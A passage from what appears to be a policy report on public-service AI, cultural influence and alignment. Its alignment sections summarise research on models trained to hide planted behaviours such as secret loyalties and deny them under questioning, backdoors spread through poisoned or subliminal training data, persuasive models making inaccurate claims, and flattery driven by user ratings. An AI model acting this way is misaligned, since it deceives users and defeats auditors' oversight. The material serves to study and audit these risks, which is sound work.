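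Regulation may also protect the largest firms from competition, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. The Digital Services Act limits this risk by reserving its strictest duties for very large platforms. The new proposal covers many more businesses, including fitness and language-learning apps, so the risk is greater. A rule against one visible feature, such as autoplay, costs less to follow than a duty to assess every possible harm, and a small firm that never used the feature would have nothing to change.

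Finally, most of these measures aim to protect the health of children and vulnerable adults, not the variety of culture. A time limit for teenagers reduces how much of a feed they see, but the feed still favours the same songs and jokes. Even the November finding against TikTok rests on the effects of videos about sadness and body image. If TikTok did stop using viewing time, it would rank every kind of video by something else, which could have a large, unplanned effect on culture. The change could also reduce variety, since likes and followers may favour famous creators even more than viewing time does. If TikTok made the change only in the EU, researchers could compare the effective number of topics and musical styles in EU feeds with the number elsewhere, before and after the change.

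## Building public-service and non-commercial AI

Banning autoplay or watch-time ranking doesn't change how a platform makes money, so its designers will keep looking for other ways to hold attention. A provider that doesn't depend on income from attention has less reason to do this. Governments, universities and charities have started to build AI this way, usually calling it "public AI". In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) blame many of AI's harms on business strategies rather than the technology, and call public AI a necessary counterbalance to corporate AI.

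Non-commercial status doesn't guarantee better incentives, though. A public service that has to justify its budget with audience figures also has a reason to keep people watching.

### Three ways to weaken commercial pressure

A non-commercial provider can serve people whom companies neglect. Romansh, one of Switzerland's national languages, has only tens of thousands of speakers, probably too few to repay a company for collecting text and testing a model in it. A public provider can do this work anyway and succeed without a large audience, but it needs lasting funding because its users will never cover the cost. Such a service adds to the culture but does not change commercial products.

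A public app can also give dissatisfied users somewhere else to go. Suppose, for illustration, that a video app earns 100 without endless scrolling and 110 with it. If a share s of its users leave for a public app because of the scrolling, the video app earns 110 × (1 − s), which is less than 100 once s exceeds about 9%. The public app can have this effect before it has many users, as long as enough people would switch. They have to know about it, find it good enough and be able to take their playlists and contacts with them, and people who enjoy endless scrolling will stay where they are.

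Public-service AI can also set a standard by which people judge its rivals. If a public video app showed that its users were just as satisfied after three months without endless scrolling, regulators and journalists could ask why commercial apps need it. The public app might need only a few thousand users, but it would have to publish its performance, measured in a way that outsiders can check and repeat on other apps.

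### Choices for the builder

Training a model from scratch gives a public developer control over all of its training data, but it is expensive. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) trained Apertus this way and released it in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the final training run took 6 million GPU hours. Sanders and Schneier estimate the computing cost at $36 million to $100 million. The low estimate covers only the final run at the cheapest commercial rate, while the high one includes earlier experiments and uses the most expensive rate.

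Training the Dutch model GPT-NL took roughly 290,000 processor-hours, or about a twentieth of Apertus's final run. This estimate is based on a presentation by GPT-NL (2026), which lists 88 processors and three passes through the training data of about a month and a half each. TNO, an applied research organisation, built the model with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research.

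Adapting another developer's model costs even less. AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, then switched to adapting other developers' models. Sanders and Schneier see this as a trade-off between cost and usefulness. One version of SEA-LION builds on Apertus. In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Leslie Teo of AI Singapore explains that researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model, and few developers publish that information.

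The better option depends on the driver. Adaptation is enough to escape commercial pressure, since a chatbot built on Google's open-weight model can run without advertising or tricks to prolong a conversation. Adaptation does much less to address biases that models share, because adapted models can inherit them and local training doesn't reliably remove them.

The builder must also decide whether to publish a model or run a service. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, describes it as a model, not a finished product for the public. Most people can't use a model's parameters directly, so they can use Apertus only if someone else builds an app on it. A builder without an app also learns little about what users want. In September 2026 the Apertus team arranged to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, the AI assistant of the Swiss company Proton, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI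 Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

Funding can come from taxes, a licence fee or foundations. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs put €13.5 million, about 75 cents per resident, into GPT-NL (NL Times, *Dutch government agencies to pilot homegrown AI model GPT-NL*). Tax funding can be generous, but each new government can withdraw it. A licence fee, which households in some countries pay directly for broadcasting, makes the provider less dependent on the yearly budget, though people might resent paying one for a chatbot they don't use.

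Foundations can act faster and across borders. Current AI, a nonprofit launched at the Paris AI summit in early 2025, started with €100 million from the French government. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google's laboratory DeepMind and the software company Salesforce joined in, and that commitments now exceed $400 million. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, says these funders expect no return. But two of them sell AI products, and all of them could decline to renew their funding.

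Running costs can bring commercial incentives back into public AI. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit website where anyone can use Apertus and similar models, has depended on donated computing. Sanders and Schneier report that it will explore paid plans and advertising.

Each kind of owner has a typical weakness:

| Who controls the service | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | A budget and ready users in government | Politicians can change the instructions or end the project |
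| Broadcaster | An audience, editors and rules on independence | It may chase ratings to defend its income |
| University | Expertise and academic freedom | Careers reward new papers more than a reliable service |
| Cooperative | Users can vote on how it works | It may lack money, and active members may not resemble the public |

Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that much of the work of maintaining a model for civic use yields no publications and counts for little in tenure reviews. Apertus's partners have therefore set up a cooperative, the Swiss Public Inference Utility. GPT-NL has instead moved toward government, with the Dutch Interior Ministry leading its next phase, according to Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026).

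### What the projects had achieved by late 2026

People downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its community, told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 deployments and more than a hundred derived models. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents. CSCS (2026) reports that journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, use it to prepare political news for their daily newsletter and to search years of parliamentary transcripts.

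Apertus comes closest to filling a gap in the market. About 40% of its training data is in languages other than English, including Romansh and Swiss German dialects. Artificialy, a company in Ticino, often prefers it for translation between the national languages. It is weaker elsewhere. The first version scored 69.6% on MMLU, a common test of knowledge, compared with over 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5, and an Artificialy specialist judged that it was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested it for answering citizens' questions, still found that it followed its sources less closely than commercial models did.

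GPT-NL is at an earlier stage. Its developers say it summarizes better than GPT-3, but that is a low bar because GPT-3 dates from 2020. According to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026), the first five pilots all involved the project's own founders or the Interior Ministry. One tests whether GPT-NL improves an assistant that nearly 30 municipalities use, which handled almost 70,000 conversations in 2024. In November, TNO described a trial at the publisher DPG Media to find out whether the model can help journalists while letting them keep their own tone of voice. That trial could reveal an effect on culture, but GPT-NL is not open to private users, so people dissatisfied with ChatGPT can't switch to it.

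The Public AI utility can. Public AI, the organisation behind it, counted more than 15,000 users in the first week. *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, by Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, later reported thousands of active users a day. Its writers work for Amazon, Intel and Public AI, so the article is partly marketing, but even by its figures the service is tiny.

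Current AI has gone furthest in designing against commercial pressure. In 2026 it launched Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that runs on Apertus and took seven weeks to build. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, Alpha Chat doesn't present itself as a person or encourage people to stay as long as possible, and it shows users how much time and energy they have spent. EPFL doesn't report how satisfied users are or how long they stay. If Current AI published both figures alongside those for a commercial chatbot, these design choices could set a standard for companion apps.

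GPT-NL has already influenced privacy and copyright standards, though these don't cover what people read or watch. Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026) reports the developers' claim that the French privacy regulator adapted its guidance in light of the project's experience. The developers also reached a paid agreement with the Dutch association of commercial news publishers, and Computer Weekly reports that other EU countries have asked how it works. This suggests that a small project can change what regulators and publishers consider possible.

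No published evidence shows that any of these projects has measurably changed what people consume. They may be too new. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, released its Prelude 9B model only in December 2026, along with its training code and much of its data, according to WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026).

### Recommenders with a public duty

Public broadcasters have worked on a related problem for longer. They run recommenders in their own news and streaming apps, and the law usually requires them to inform people and reflect their country's diversity. At Swedish Radio, journalists rate each news story for its importance and for how long it will stay relevant. The app uses those ratings to order the stories, so a story can lead the page without attracting the most clicks. Germany's ZDF measures how varied its recommendations are, how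 much of its catalogue they reach, and how often people click on them.

In *Inform, educate, entertain… and recommend?* (2022), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that public-service broadcasters struggled to quantify broad aims such as diversity and still relied heavily on engagement to judge whether a recommender worked.

There is also no good evidence that the systems broaden people's habits. The closest test, on pass Culture, left that question open. Swedish Radio could run a better test by randomly assigning users to a ranking based on editors' ratings or one based on clicks. It would have to follow them for months and ask what they heard elsewhere, because a listener may get more foreign news from the public app but less from other sources.

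### What public broadcasting suggests

Public AI's *About us* offers "a BBC for AI" as a model. Public broadcasting is a good test of the idea because it has spent decades filling gaps, competing for audiences and setting standards.

The case that public broadcasting increases domestic production is fairly strong. In *What If There Were No BBC Television?* (2014), Patrick Barwise and Robert Picard estimated that spending on new British programmes would fall by 25 to 50% if BBC television disappeared, even though commercial channels would gain viewers and income. They modelled a situation nobody has observed, and their estimate depends on how much of the new income those channels would spend on British programmes instead of imports or dividends.

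Comparisons between countries suggest the same for news. James Curran and colleagues (2009) compared Denmark, Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found that public television covered public affairs and foreign news more, and that people knew more about these subjects where public television was strong. These countries differ in much besides their television, so a later study by Stuart Soroka and colleagues (2013), which compared viewers within each of six countries, is more convincing. People who watched public news generally knew more than those who watched commercial news, but this was not true of every public broadcaster, and a broadcaster's independence and public funding seemed to matter.

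It is harder to show that public broadcasters improve their rivals. McKinsey argued in a 1999 study for the BBC that commercial channels offered more distinctive programmes in countries where the public broadcaster was both distinctive and popular. But viewers in those countries may have wanted such programmes anyway, and the BBC stood to benefit from that conclusion.

The opposite worry is that a subsidized broadcaster drives commercial ones out of business. Annika Sehl, Richard Fletcher and Robert Picard (2020) looked for evidence of this in the 28 countries then in the EU and found little or none. Their comparison can't rule out some harm, since a rich country can afford both strong public media and strong commercial media.

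All of this supports the counterweight idea for providers with a large audience and a secure income, but no public AI project has either. For years, the public channel was one of only a handful available to viewers, whereas a public chatbot has to compete with products already on people's phones. The BBC also collects more than £3 billion a year in licence fees, while GPT-NL's whole starting budget equals little more than one day of that income.

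### Weak models, borrowed chips and political owners

Critics of public models most often say they are too weak to attract users. Soon after Apertus launched, some users called it "unusable". Defenders reply that most tasks don't need the best model. Saskia Lensink, GPT-NL's product manager, argued at a Dutch hackathon that "good enough" might be exactly what Europe needs, according to IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026). Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy told Swissinfo that his firm uses Apertus "because it's a good model", not out of charity. Sanders and Schneier suggest that people might prefer Apertus's answer to GPT-5's about a third of the time, though they extrapolate from comparisons of other models.

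The reply works for translating official letters, but it is less convincing for someone choosing a free chatbot for the evening, who loses nothing by picking the stronger one. Other defenders, including Schlag on Apertus, say that competing was never the point. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute says in Mother Jones' *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026) that public AI is less about taking market share than about making sure the big companies "aren't the only players in town". But a provider that doesn't compete for users can't threaten anyone's income. It can still fill gaps and set standards, and its supporters would do better to claim only that, or to build a service on a stronger open-weight model.

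Public projects also depend on the companies they are supposed to offset. CSCS trained Apertus on Nvidia chips. Public AI built its launch service on Amazon's cloud and uses an Amazon product to block prohibited topics. TNO's staff use Microsoft's Copilot by default and turn to GPT-NL when data are sensitive. Defenders can answer that open models are portable. Public AI began with six computing partners in five countries, so it could move if Amazon raised prices or imposed unwelcome rules. Dependence on chips is harder to escape, but it doesn't affect which kinds of songs get promoted. Dependence on distribution affects culture more directly. If people find a public broadcaster's films mainly through YouTube, YouTube's ranking system still determines which of them get seen.

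Political interference has damaged public broadcasting. After 2015, Poland's governing party took control of public television and turned its news into propaganda. In 2025, the US Congress withdrew about $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting. A public AI model would be easier to manipulate than a newsroom, because one hidden instruction can change every answer without any journalist's agreement.

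Apertus's developers have responded by keeping politicians out of their decisions. They wrote a charter of eleven principles themselves and trained the model to follow it. In a survey of about 140 Swiss residents, average agreement with the principles was 97%, but broad statements about privacy or autonomy are easy to agree with. The developers used Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score how well Apertus followed the charter, so a foreign model helped to interpret Swiss values. Sanders and Schneier point out that Apertus's independence gives citizens less say over it than over a public water company. The team plans a more democratic process for revising the charter. It has also published the weights, data and training methods, so outsiders can check the model for a slant.

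Crowding out could take a different form in AI than in television. Apertus, the free Swiss model, is unlikely to hurt OpenAI, but it could take customers from a small translation firm. So far it seems to have helped some small firms, since companies such as Artificialy sell services built on it. Competition for public resources is a more pressing concern. Apertus uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing capacity, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about how to allocate it. The Dutch government has set aside a further €120 million from 2027 for a European AI project, according to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026). Supporters can argue that such money builds skills a country would otherwise have to buy abroad. But if the aim is more Dutch films and novels, paying people to make them is more direct, and the government should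 compare what each option would add.

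## What alignment work can and cannot do about deliberate influence

The operators of a public chatbot with secure funding have little reason to hold anyone's attention, but a minister could still order them to make the chatbot present one version of the country's history as settled, which would be goal-directed influence. Alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, seems to be the research field closest to this problem. Developers write rules for a model's behaviour, train the model to follow them and test whether it does.

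The definition leaves open whose intentions count. A chatbot has a developer who trains it, an operator who builds a product on it and writes its system prompt, and users who talk to it. One company is often both developer and operator. If that company wants to mislead its users, a model can't be aligned with both the company and the users.

### Three sources of influence

A model may pick up *unintended goals* in training. For example, a chatbot might learn to talk people out of supporting AI regulation even though nobody at the company wanted this. *Owners' instructions* come from a developer or operator who wants the model to favour a party, a religion or a product. *Planted material* comes from outsiders who can't instruct the model but can publish text that it will learn from or look up.

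Whether a perfectly aligned model would stop the influence depends on the source and on whom the model is aligned with:

| Source of influence | Model aligned with its owner | Model aligned with rules that protect users |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended goals | Stops it | Stops it |
| Owners' instructions | Carries them out | Refuses what the rules forbid, until the owner changes the rules |
| Planted material | Stops it in part | Stops it in part |

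Alignment removes unintended goals by definition. It can make owner-directed influence worse, because a more obedient model carries out a bad instruction more reliably.

Planted material can change what a model does, for instance by teaching it to praise a politician whenever a certain phrase appears. Such a model is no longer aligned, so preventing this is part of alignment work. Planted material can also change what a model treats as true. If a government fills the web with articles that call a minority language a corrupt dialect, a model may repeat the claim without having any harmful goal. Good alignment would make the model weigh its sources and express uncertainty, but it can't supply evidence that nobody has published.

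### How far a conversation can move people

All three sources matter more if AI systems are good at changing minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Conversation was much more persuasive than a written message. Talking with GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points further than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

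The experiment also shows how an owner could make a model more persuasive. Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Tailoring arguments to each person added less than half a point. For open-weight models, the researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change someone's mind most, and sent that one. This added 2.3 points on average. It made a small Llama model about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger system, so an influence campaign doesn't need the best model.

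Persuasiveness may come at the expense of accuracy. Under the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, 29.7% of the factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims were probably a by-product of making the models more persuasive, because telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. A rule against lying would therefore not remove much of the persuasive effect, since a model can select true facts that all support one side.

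AI systems changed people's attitudes more than skilled humans did in four experiments with 6,923 people, reported by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, ordinary members of the public moved attitudes by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 13. Debaters who practised against the AI and studied its replies improved to 9.7, though the gain was small enough to be chance.

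The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that a messaging service could reduce the advantage without knowing the model's aims, by limiting how much text an automated account sends per minute. The limit would do little about a chatbot that people consult because it answers quickly and at length.

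AI also changed what people did. People who talked to an AI about Save the Children gave 21.3 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than those who chatted about something else. Professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 points.

### From an attitude to a culture

These results capture only people's reactions right after a conversation, so none of them measures cultural drift. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants in the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. There was no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

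If a campaign got a tenth of all adults to have one such conversation, and each kept a shift of 1.9 points, the average attitude across the population would move by 0.19 points on a 100-point scale. The real figure could be lower, because participants were paid and many people would close the chat window without payment. Opposing campaigns could also use the same models and partly cancel each other out.

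A chatbot that someone consults every day might have a larger effect, or people might get used to it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research. Their experiments also don't show whether persuaded people pass the view on to friends or children, which is how an opinion becomes part of a culture. And they tested open argument for a policy, whereas the writing assistant in the experiment Naaman described influenced people without arguing with them. An owner who wanted to change a culture would probably find that method easier to sustain.

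### Published rules and tests of political slant

The most direct way for developers to address deliberate influence is to publish rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users toward its own agenda, including by stressing some viewpoints and omitting others. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids manipulation and makes even-handedness on political questions the default. Operators may change some defaults, for example to get one-sided arguments for debating practice, but may not turn Claude against its users.

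Rules like these require more of a model than obedience, since they protect users from operators. When the rules are published, outsiders can also test the model against them, and if it favors one party, the company will find it harder to dismiss this as a matter of taste. But the company can rewrite its rules, and it can train another model under different ones for a government or a private client.

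Researchers can test a model for slant by sending it pairs of requests that differ only in their politics, such as an essay defending Democratic health policy and one defending Republican health policy, and comparing the effort it puts into each. Anthropic did this with 1,350 pairs in November 2025 and rated Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed in 95% of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. The grader was a Claude model, and all of the models tested are now old.

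Such a test can detect a crude instruction to favour one party, but it would miss influence on subjects where American parties agree or have no position. A model could write equally good essays for both sides on health care and still base its answers in every conversation about ageing parents on the premise that adult children should put their own careers first. An owner who knew the test could also keep the model neutral on party politics while slanting its answers on everything else.

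### When users hand over their judgment

A model doesn't need to persuade people who have already decided to do what it tells them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this kind of deference in 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Other Claude models read and classified the conversations so the researchers did not have to see them. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

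The study distinguishes three risks: users may come away with false beliefs, let the AI make moral judgments for them, or let it take over decisions that depend on their values. The severe form of the most common risk, false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 cases a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three risks were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

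In the moral cases, users asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and the model often gave a verdict, such as calling the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users seldom objected. If millions of people get such verdicts from one model, the standard of acceptable behaviour behind them could spread without anyone intending it. Anyone who deliberately changed those verdicts would also reach people who had stopped checking them.

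Most of this harm is potential. In about one conversation in 2,000, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about one in 5,600, they found signs of regret or other evidence of unwanted action. They found no confirmed case in which someone's moral judgment had departed from their own values. A single transcript would rarely reveal one, since people who have absorbed a model's values have no reason to complain.

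The findings about training are more troubling. Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues then tested a model that scores answers for preference training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer that took more of the decision away from the user.

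OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Both companies' reports suggest that when alignment fails, it tends to fail toward what pleases people in the moment. In Claude.ai conversations that users rated, risky cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't say whether the models, the users or the people who leave ratings had changed.

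### Looking for hidden objectives

Flattery is at least visible in the transcript, but a model with a hidden loyalty might behave normally until someone asks about a particular country. To test how well auditors can detect hidden behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours across the models, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

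An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of the investigations when the agent used only ordinary chat. The best additional tool had another model write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of as a chatbot, and this raised the rate to 58%. Tools that examine the model's internal state did worse. This is encouraging for outside auditors, although they would still need more access than a normal chat app gives them.

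Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on how the models had been trained. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of investigations when the models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less when models had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all if the researchers had also penalized them for admitting the behaviour. An owner who wants to hide a behaviour can therefore choose the training method that is hardest to audit.

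The test was also easier than a real audit. The agent knew that every model had something to hide, and one correct guess in ten counted as success. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better. But *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) reports that detectors which did well in controlled tests failed in open-ended conditions, and that more capable models did not close the gap. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim, though a confirmed finding can be strong evidence of one.

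### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing suspicious text from the training data may not keep a political leaning out of a model. Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. When they trained a "student" model on the numbers alone, it began to name that animal as its favourite. They called this subliminal learning. If a political leaning could spread the same way, a developer who trained a new model on an old one's output could pass the leaning on even if the data contained no political text.

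Subliminal learning is less worrying if the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in open-weight models using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by leaving a model's parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them. In one case, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a medium-sized addition, but only to 10.3% with the largest one. Removing the system prompt that the student model had seen in training reduced the share from 50.4% to 12.9%. When the researchers trained all the parameters, the effect disappeared. They could not examine OpenAI's commercial models, in which the original experiment had found the effect reliably.

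Later work makes the effect harder to dismiss. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that models can pass on a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when triggered) and a tendency to hack, as well as preferences, though it also reports that the effect depends on the exact setup. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student trained by a teacher with one favourite colour may also shift toward similar colours, sometimes more than toward the teacher's own. An auditor who looks only for the original trait could miss related traits.

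Defences are partial. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method for developers who have several datasets for the same task. If only a minority of the datasets carry a trait, the method keeps it from showing in the model's output, but the model can still acquire it. For now, a developer can reduce the risk by avoiding training data from models whose owners it doesn't trust. Deliberately spreading a worldview this way would be unreliable, and a model's owner has much simpler ways to spread one.

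### Owners and states in practice

The simplest way to influence a chatbot's answers deliberately is through its system prompt. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. According to xAI, someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt so that Grok would give a specific answer on a political topic. The company promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's prompts.

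Publishing instructions takes little effort and makes such changes easier to spot, but it covers only what the owner writes down. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own view on controversial subjects, although its prompt contained no instruction to do so. xAI explained that the model identified xAI as its maker and tried to match the company's position. The owner might also publish something other than the real prompt, so an auditor should compare the product's answers with those the same model gives under the published prompt.

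A state can instruct owners through the law. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". Disclosure adds little, since the instruction is already public and users in China can't easily switch to a model that doesn't comply with it.

States can also influence models they don't control. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, in 33% of its tests. The network had published 3.6 million articles in the previous year, apparently aimed more at machines than at its few human readers. But later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found that only 5% of the chatbot answers they collected repeated disinformation and 8% cited the network. They concluded that chatbots used Pravda mainly where reliable sources had written little.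 If they are right, publishing good reporting on neglected subjects would be a better remedy than changing the models.

Text aimed at human readers can also affect models. Hannah Waight and colleagues found Chinese state media in a large open collection of training text, and showed that further training on such material made a model's answers more favourable to China's government. Influencing a model deliberately may take few documents. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much simpler than changing how they describe history. Developers can respond by recording where training text comes from and limiting the weight of any one publisher.

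Dispersed ownership reduces the damage any one owner can do. Suppose a slanted instruction moves users' attitudes by 2 points. If the chatbot serves 60% of the population, the average moves by 1.2 points. If it serves 10%, the average moves by 0.2 points, and users can compare its answers with those of nine others. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a dispute depend on the same few models, the companies behind them can decide which positions those models will argue for. Dispersed ownership addresses this concern too. But it would not help if all ten owners trained on the same planted text, and having more owners makes it more likely that at least one will be a propagandist.

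### Can culture drift if every model is aligned?

Even if all of this worked, so that no model had a hidden aim, no owner gave a manipulative instruction and no planted text got through, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could still lose influence over culture. An example with invented numbers shows how. In a community of 100,000 people, each person gains 1 unit of benefit by letting an assistant polish their writing. Each person who does so also makes the community's writing slightly more uniform, which reduces every member's benefit by 0.00002 units. Users lose almost nothing from their own decision, so the assistant is right to tell each of them that polishing is worthwhile. But if all 100,000 do it, each person gains 1 unit and loses 2.

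Every assistant has served its user faithfully, yet the community is worse off. The example shows that the claim is logically sound, because aligning assistants with each user separately doesn't protect users from the losses they impose on one another. It doesn't show that real cultural losses are this large. If the loss per person were 0.000005, everyone would come out 0.5 ahead.

The natural reply is that this is a poor kind of alignment, and that a model that really served people's interests would tell them where things were heading and help them respond. A warning alone would change little, since a fully informed person still gains 1 by polishing. Helping people coordinate could change more. An assistant could draft an agreement under which a magazine's contributors stop using AI for their prose once 80% of them have signed, so that nobody has to give up the advantage alone. It could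 also find the other contributors and answer their objections.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice and coordinate in time, because the economy, culture and the state influence one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use that money to sway public opinion and the laws that might restrain them. AI might still help people coordinate, but if this argument is right, the assistants' owners may have reasons not to offer that help. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed suggest another obstacle, since an assistant that questions what its users want may lose them to one that doesn't.

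An assistant can't detect cultural drift from a single conversation. It would need measurements of what many people write and watch, and a baseline to compare them with, and somebody would have to decide which changes deserve a warning. If one company's model persuaded hundreds of millions of people that a certain style of writing or family life was in danger, that would be goal-directed influence on culture too, even if the cause were good. A safer assistant would give people the evidence when they ask, including evidence that a change is harmless, and help them carry out whatever they agree on.

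## How far to personalize: homogenization against fragmentation

An assistant that serves its user faithfully can still make everyone's writing more alike. Personalization, which adapts a system's output to what it knows about each user, could counter this homogenization, because differently adapted assistants should produce different texts. But if those assistants also choose different news and recommend different books, the result could be fragmentation, in which people see, read and refer to fewer of the same things and may have little left to talk about.

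### Three levels of diversity

Diversity can mean the variety one person encounters, the differences between people, or the variety in the whole population. A remedy can raise one of these while lowering another. The table extends an example from *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020). Four people can listen to shows A, B, C and D, and each divides their time equally among the shows they hear.

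| What the four people hear | Within one person | Between people | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A / B / C / D | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| AB / AB / AB / AB | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| AB / AB / CD / CD | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| ABCD / ABCD / ABCD / ABCD | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The columns for one person and for the whole population give effective numbers of shows. The column between them is the population's number divided by the individual's, which gives the effective number of completely different diets.

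If a recommender moves people from the first row to the second, each person hears more shows, but the population hears only half as many as before. If it moves them from the last row to the first, each person goes from four shows to one, and no two people hear the same show. The population still hears four shows in total, so an audit that measured only that total would find no change.

### Shared and personal writing assistants

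Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model how AI assistance changes writing style over time. They describe a style by how often a writer uses certain features, such as particular words or sentence structures. In each round, a writer moves part of the way toward a target:

target = (1 − λ) × the writer's preferred style + λ × the model's style.

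The number λ (lambda) measures conformity. At 0 the writer ignores the model's style, and at 1 the writer adopts it completely. If the target stays the same and the writer covers a tenth of the remaining distance each round, covering 90% of the original distance takes about 22 rounds.

Thejaswi and colleagues compare a shared model that never changes, a shared model that keeps retraining on everyone's writing, and personal models that retrain on a mix of their own user's writing and everyone's. The personal models' degree of personalization, ρ (rho), ranges from 0, where all the new training text comes from the whole group, to 1, where it all comes from the model's own user.

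For example, one writer prefers to use a feature in 80% of cases and another in 20%. Both have a conformity of 0.5, and both count equally in retraining. These long-run results are arithmetic from the paper's equations, not measurements of real writers:

| Assistant | First writer | Second writer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Shared model fixed at 90% | 85% | 55% | 30 |
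| Shared model retrained on both writers | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Personal models, ρ = 0 | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Personal models, ρ = 0.5 | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| Personal models, ρ = 1 | 80% | 20% | 60 |

The retrained shared model settles at 50%, the average of the two preferences, so the first writer ends up at 65%, halfway between 80% and 50%. With personal models, the original gap is multiplied by (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ). When λ and ρ are both 0.5, this is 0.5/0.75, so the gap falls from 60 points to 40.

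Retraining a shared model on its users' writing leaves the writers as similar as before but removes the model's own slant. The fixed model raises average use of the feature from 50% to 70%, while the retrained one keeps it at 50%. This result depends on the writers conforming equally. If the first writer had a conformity of 0.2 and the second 0.8, the retrained model would settle at 68%, because the writer who conforms less has more influence on what the model learns.

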